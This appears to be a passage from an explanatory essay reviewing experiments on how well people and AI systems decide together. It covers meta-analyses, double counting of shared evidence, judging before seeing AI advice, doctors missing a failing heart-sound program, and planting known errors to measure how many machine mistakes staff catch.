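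With only 34 results, the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices from a fixed set was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks leave more room to divide the work. For example, a person can have the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

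The true loss is probably a little smaller than 0.23, because the pair was compared with whichever member scored higher, and when two scores are close, the higher one is often partly luck. An organisation also may not know in advance whether the person or the machine is better. An average score treats all mistakes alike, but a hospital might accept ten more minor errors per thousand patients if involving a doctor prevented one death.

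### Why it matters who is stronger

One experiment tested several tasks with the same design and an AI that was equally accurate at each. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

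That may be true, but the same pattern would appear even if people judged the AI equally well in both tasks. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions. When the AI disagrees with her, she switches to its answer 50% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

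| | Person right 90%, AI right 80% | Person right 80%, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Only the person right, and she keeps her answer | 18% × 0.8 = 14.4% | 8% × 0.8 = 6.4% |
| Only the AI right, and she switches | 8% × 0.5 = 4.0% | 18% × 0.5 = 9.0% |
| Pair right | 90.4% | 87.4% |

She has some skill at telling good advice from bad, and it is the same in both columns. When she is stronger than the AI, this skill is enough for the two together to beat either one alone. When the AI is stronger, she improves on her own 80% but falls short of its 90%, because she keeps too many of her own wrong answers. To beat a stronger AI, she would have to accept its answer by default and overrule it only when she had a good reason, which is hard if she doesn't know that it is better than she is.

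### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was built for narrow prediction tasks. Since then, generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, has become much more capable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only experiments with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The version of 26 October 2026 includes 420 papers.

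Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, about one in eight, because the rest had not tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to 0.20. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. The gains of 0.64 and 0.53 may therefore be too high.

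Better AI has not removed the loss, and the two-column example suggests why. As AI improves, more tasks move from the first column to the second, where people can gain a lot from the AI and still hold it back. The newer review probably also lags behind the technology, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

Pairs seemed to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments of this kind, too few for a firm result. In the newer review, AI that explained its answers was associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

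Their method has a weakness that the formula for passed errors would predict. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company rechecked samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. But the researchers point out that different models may make similar errors, so agreement does not establish that the numbers are right.

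The pooled experiments only partly answer the objection. They show that pairs normally do worse than their better member, at least in the tasks researchers chose to study, but not how often a pair in a police station or a hospital makes a serious mistake.

### Counting shared evidence twice

A second opinion can be very valuable if it rests on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If there is only one result and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor already saw, the chance is still 6.5%.

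A doctor who believed it was 83% would show correlation neglect, like the radiologists who read chest X-rays. Amin and colleagues work out how this mistake affects a pair as the AI improves. To illustrate their model, suppose a surveyor values a house from the prices of 100 similar houses. A program does the same from its own list of sales, two-thirds of which the surveyor also knows. Both also use general information about local prices, which is as informative as another 100 sales.

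The surveyor sees the program's valuation and gives it the right weight for the number of sales behind it, but forgets that many of them are the same as hers. Let P stand for general knowledge, H for the surveyor's sales, A for the program's sales and S for the sales they share, all in hundreds, and let T = P + H + A. The average squared error is then

Surveyor alone: 1/(P + H)

Program alone: 1/(P + A)

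Surveyor who uses the program but ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2S/T²

An error of 1 is what someone with only the general knowledge would have.

| Sales the program uses | Sales the surveyor also knows | Surveyor alone | Program alone | Surveyor with program, ignoring the overlap | Surveyor with program, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
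| 150 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When the program has 30 sales, only ten are new to the surveyor, and counting the other 20 twice hurts the pair's valuation more than the ten new sales help it. With 90 sales, the new information outweighs the double counting, and the pair beats both members. With 150 sales, the program has all 100 of the surveyor's sales and 50 more, so she should adopt its valuation. Instead she counts her own 100 sales twice and the 50 new ones once, which pulls the result back towards what she already believed.

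In this example, the program starts to help her once it has more than about 67 sales, and does better without her once it has more than about 111. These limits depend heavily on the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak program helps someone who ignores the overlap. If it is above three quarters, the pair never beats both members, however good the program is. If it is only 10%, the surveyor remains useful until the program has nearly six times as many sales as she has.

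Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually do best. In their model, this happens only because of how people use the advice, since someone who allowed for the overlap between their own information and the machine's would never make the result worse. An employer could therefore train people to ask what the machine has already taken into account, and give them information it lacks, such as the clinical history that helped the chest radiologists.

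The model assumes that people know exactly how accurate the machine is, but the chest radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also double counted. It also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, but the overlap would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data. The paper leaves measuring the overlap in real tasks to future research.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

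People often have to use AI on a new kind of question, where nobody has checked its accuracy. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a careful person can be sure that using AI in this situation will make her do better than she would alone. This is easier than beating whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is better alone.

Suppose a scientist forecasts the results of experiments and asks a language model to do the same. She can easily find out how often their forecasts agree, but until the results come in, she cannot tell whether they agree because both are right or because both make the same mistakes. If they mostly share mistakes, then when their forecasts differ, moving hers toward the model's may not make it more accurate, and may even make it less accurate.

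Byun and Wilder prove that a person can use a model to improve her forecasts on average if two conditions hold. The model's forecasts must be related to the truth by at least some known amount, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers. She starts from her own forecast and moves it slightly in the direction of the part of the model's answer that she could not have predicted from her own. This works however good or bad the model is within those limits.

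If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only when

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance between her errors and the model's that she considers possible. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and n is 20%, γ has to be below 0.1. If n is 60%, γ only has to be below 0.3. An expert therefore needs a model that makes different mistakes from hers, while a poor forecaster can gain from one that shares many of her mistakes.

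The researchers then tested whether two current models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, meet these conditions on two data sets. The first had 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second had forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The errors of people and models were positively correlated in both, at 0.96 for ForecastBench and 0.22 for the survey experiments.

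Some of the 0.96 probably comes from the questions rather than from similar thinking. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance when nobody could have known better, and it happens, both are 40 points too low. The human forecasts in this data set also had an average squared error of 0.51, while always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would give 0.25. The survey experiments may be the better test.

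Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently, for instance by telling them to argue against the obvious answer or to look for what people had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task produced a negative correlation. In the survey experiments, telling the model to argue against the obvious answer changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became about 23% worse, but they gave a lower error than its ordinary forecasts when combined with the human ones. The best partner for a person may therefore not be the most accurate model. The improvement was small, however, with an error about 6% lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

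### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to keep a machine from influencing a person is to ask for the person's judgement first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants read witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A simulated AI also gave a rating, which was sometimes the opposite of what the statements suggested. Half of the participants gave their rating before seeing the AI's, and the others gave it afterwards.

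In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. Those who had judged first then saw the rating, and both groups could confirm or change their answers. The share who were right fell to 43% among those who had judged first and to 34% in the other group, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

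Few people accepted the wrong rating outright. Among those who had judged first, ten of 74 did so, while 32 chose "medium", halfway between the rating the evidence supported and the AI's rating. An employer that counted only how often staff accept wrong advice would miss this partial influence.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. Judgements were again more accurate before people had seen the AI's rating, but judging first made little difference to the final judgements. When people could see the AI's wrong ratings, only 31% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30% of the others. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should examine the cases where the person and the AI disagree. An organisation could also average the person's first judgement with the AI's rating, as researchers did with the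 separate ratings of faces, so that the person can't abandon a correct first judgement.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound program

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that appeared to come from an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate. The researchers actually set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the advice and could then change their answer.

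The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the pair should beat the AI, or at least do no worse than the person alone. The pair failed the first standard with the good AI and the second with the bad AI.

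Judging first showed no sign of helping, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, the gap may be partly due to chance.

Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Their disagreements with the AI gave them plenty of evidence, since someone who is right 80% of the time would disagree with it on about 26% of the recordings in the first block and on 80% in the last. Many participants seem to have taken the disagreements as a reason to doubt themselves. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers as the experiment went on, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate.

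In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They therefore cannot be certain whether the wrong advice or the mismatch caused the low scores. The wrong advice seems more likely, because people who judged first saw the same mismatched pictures before the advice appeared and still did about as well as in earlier blocks. The order of the blocks was fixed, and a real program would rarely fail so completely, so the size of the drop in scores will not carry over to a clinic.

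### Warnings and responsibility

It is easier to warn people than to change the order in which they work. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A program had rated the applicants, and the researchers had built three errors into its ratings for each post. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors. Others read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read neither.

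People who had read the warning checked more on some measures. For the first post they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight in the control group. But they did not choose better applicants: they picked 4.4 of the five right applicants for each post, while the control group picked 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, which could make a company think the warning had worked. Stressing responsibility made no significant difference to checking or choices.

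The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since all groups picked more than four of the five right applicants. Participants who checked more chose better, but this may be because more careful people do both. The experiment also cannot show whether writing down reasons helps, because participants never actually had to explain their choices.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, judging first looks effective if one measures the first judgement, but not if one measures the final one. In the hiring experiment, warnings look effective if one counts the pages people opened, but not if one counts the right applicants they chose. Warnings did reduce errors, however, in the experiments with an invented disease.

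Tasks also differ in whether a second look can settle a disagreement. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice did better than those who saw the advice first. The safety net in the German screening study also helped radiologists after they had judged an image, by marking an area they could examine again. The heart-sound program gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who was unsure could replay the sound but had little else to help decide which judgment was right.

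The machine's accuracy matters too. Judging a case before seeing the machine's advice should make people rely less on that advice, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. An experiment with mostly wrong advice will therefore favour judging first more than one with a realistic mixture. The machine's accuracy can also depend on the person using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people took ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who had taken the scan, and its advice did not improve decisions about biopsies.

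Small samples explain some of the remaining differences. None of these experiments had people judge first for months, so they cannot rule out that the practice preserves skills that would otherwise fade.

### Planting known errors in live work

An employer cannot tell from these experiments how many of its own machine's errors its staff catch. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, hospitals should record the doctor's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, and look at changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. This works only where somebody later learns the right answer. An employer could instead plant errors on purpose. Kupfer and colleagues suggest doing this in hiring software and pointing out the errors that staff overlook, though they did not test it.

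Suppose a bank plants 100 wrong recommendations among many thousands of real ones, and its staff correct 70. The conditional miss rate for planted errors is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 39%. If the staff corrected 140 real errors in the same period, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the machine made about 140/0.7 = 200 errors and the staff missed about 60 of them. The bank could not have estimated the 60 from its ordinary records, because they contain only the errors somebody noticed.

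The bank can plant wrong advice to measure commission errors and remove correct warnings to measure omission errors. It should also include cases where it knows the machine is right, because staff could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If it plants equal numbers of errors in favour of and against different groups of customers, it can also measure selective override.

The estimate will be too optimistic if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Reusing the machine's past errors would help, but somebody caught those, so they may be easier to spot than errors that nobody caught. Staff who know about the tests may also check more carefully. This is useful in everyday work, and Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. But if the tests do make staff more careful, the measured miss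 rate applies only while the tests continue. Someone must also remove every planted error before it can harm anyone.

An employer could also use planted errors to find out whether judging first helps in its own workplace. It could randomly assign staff to judge before or after seeing the machine's answer, then compare their miss rates. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20% with reasonable certainty would take about 290 planted errors in each group. If the employer kept errors rare by planting one in every 1,000 cases, each group would have to handle 290,000 cases. That would be feasible for a national screening programme or a large bank, but too many cases for a single court or police department.
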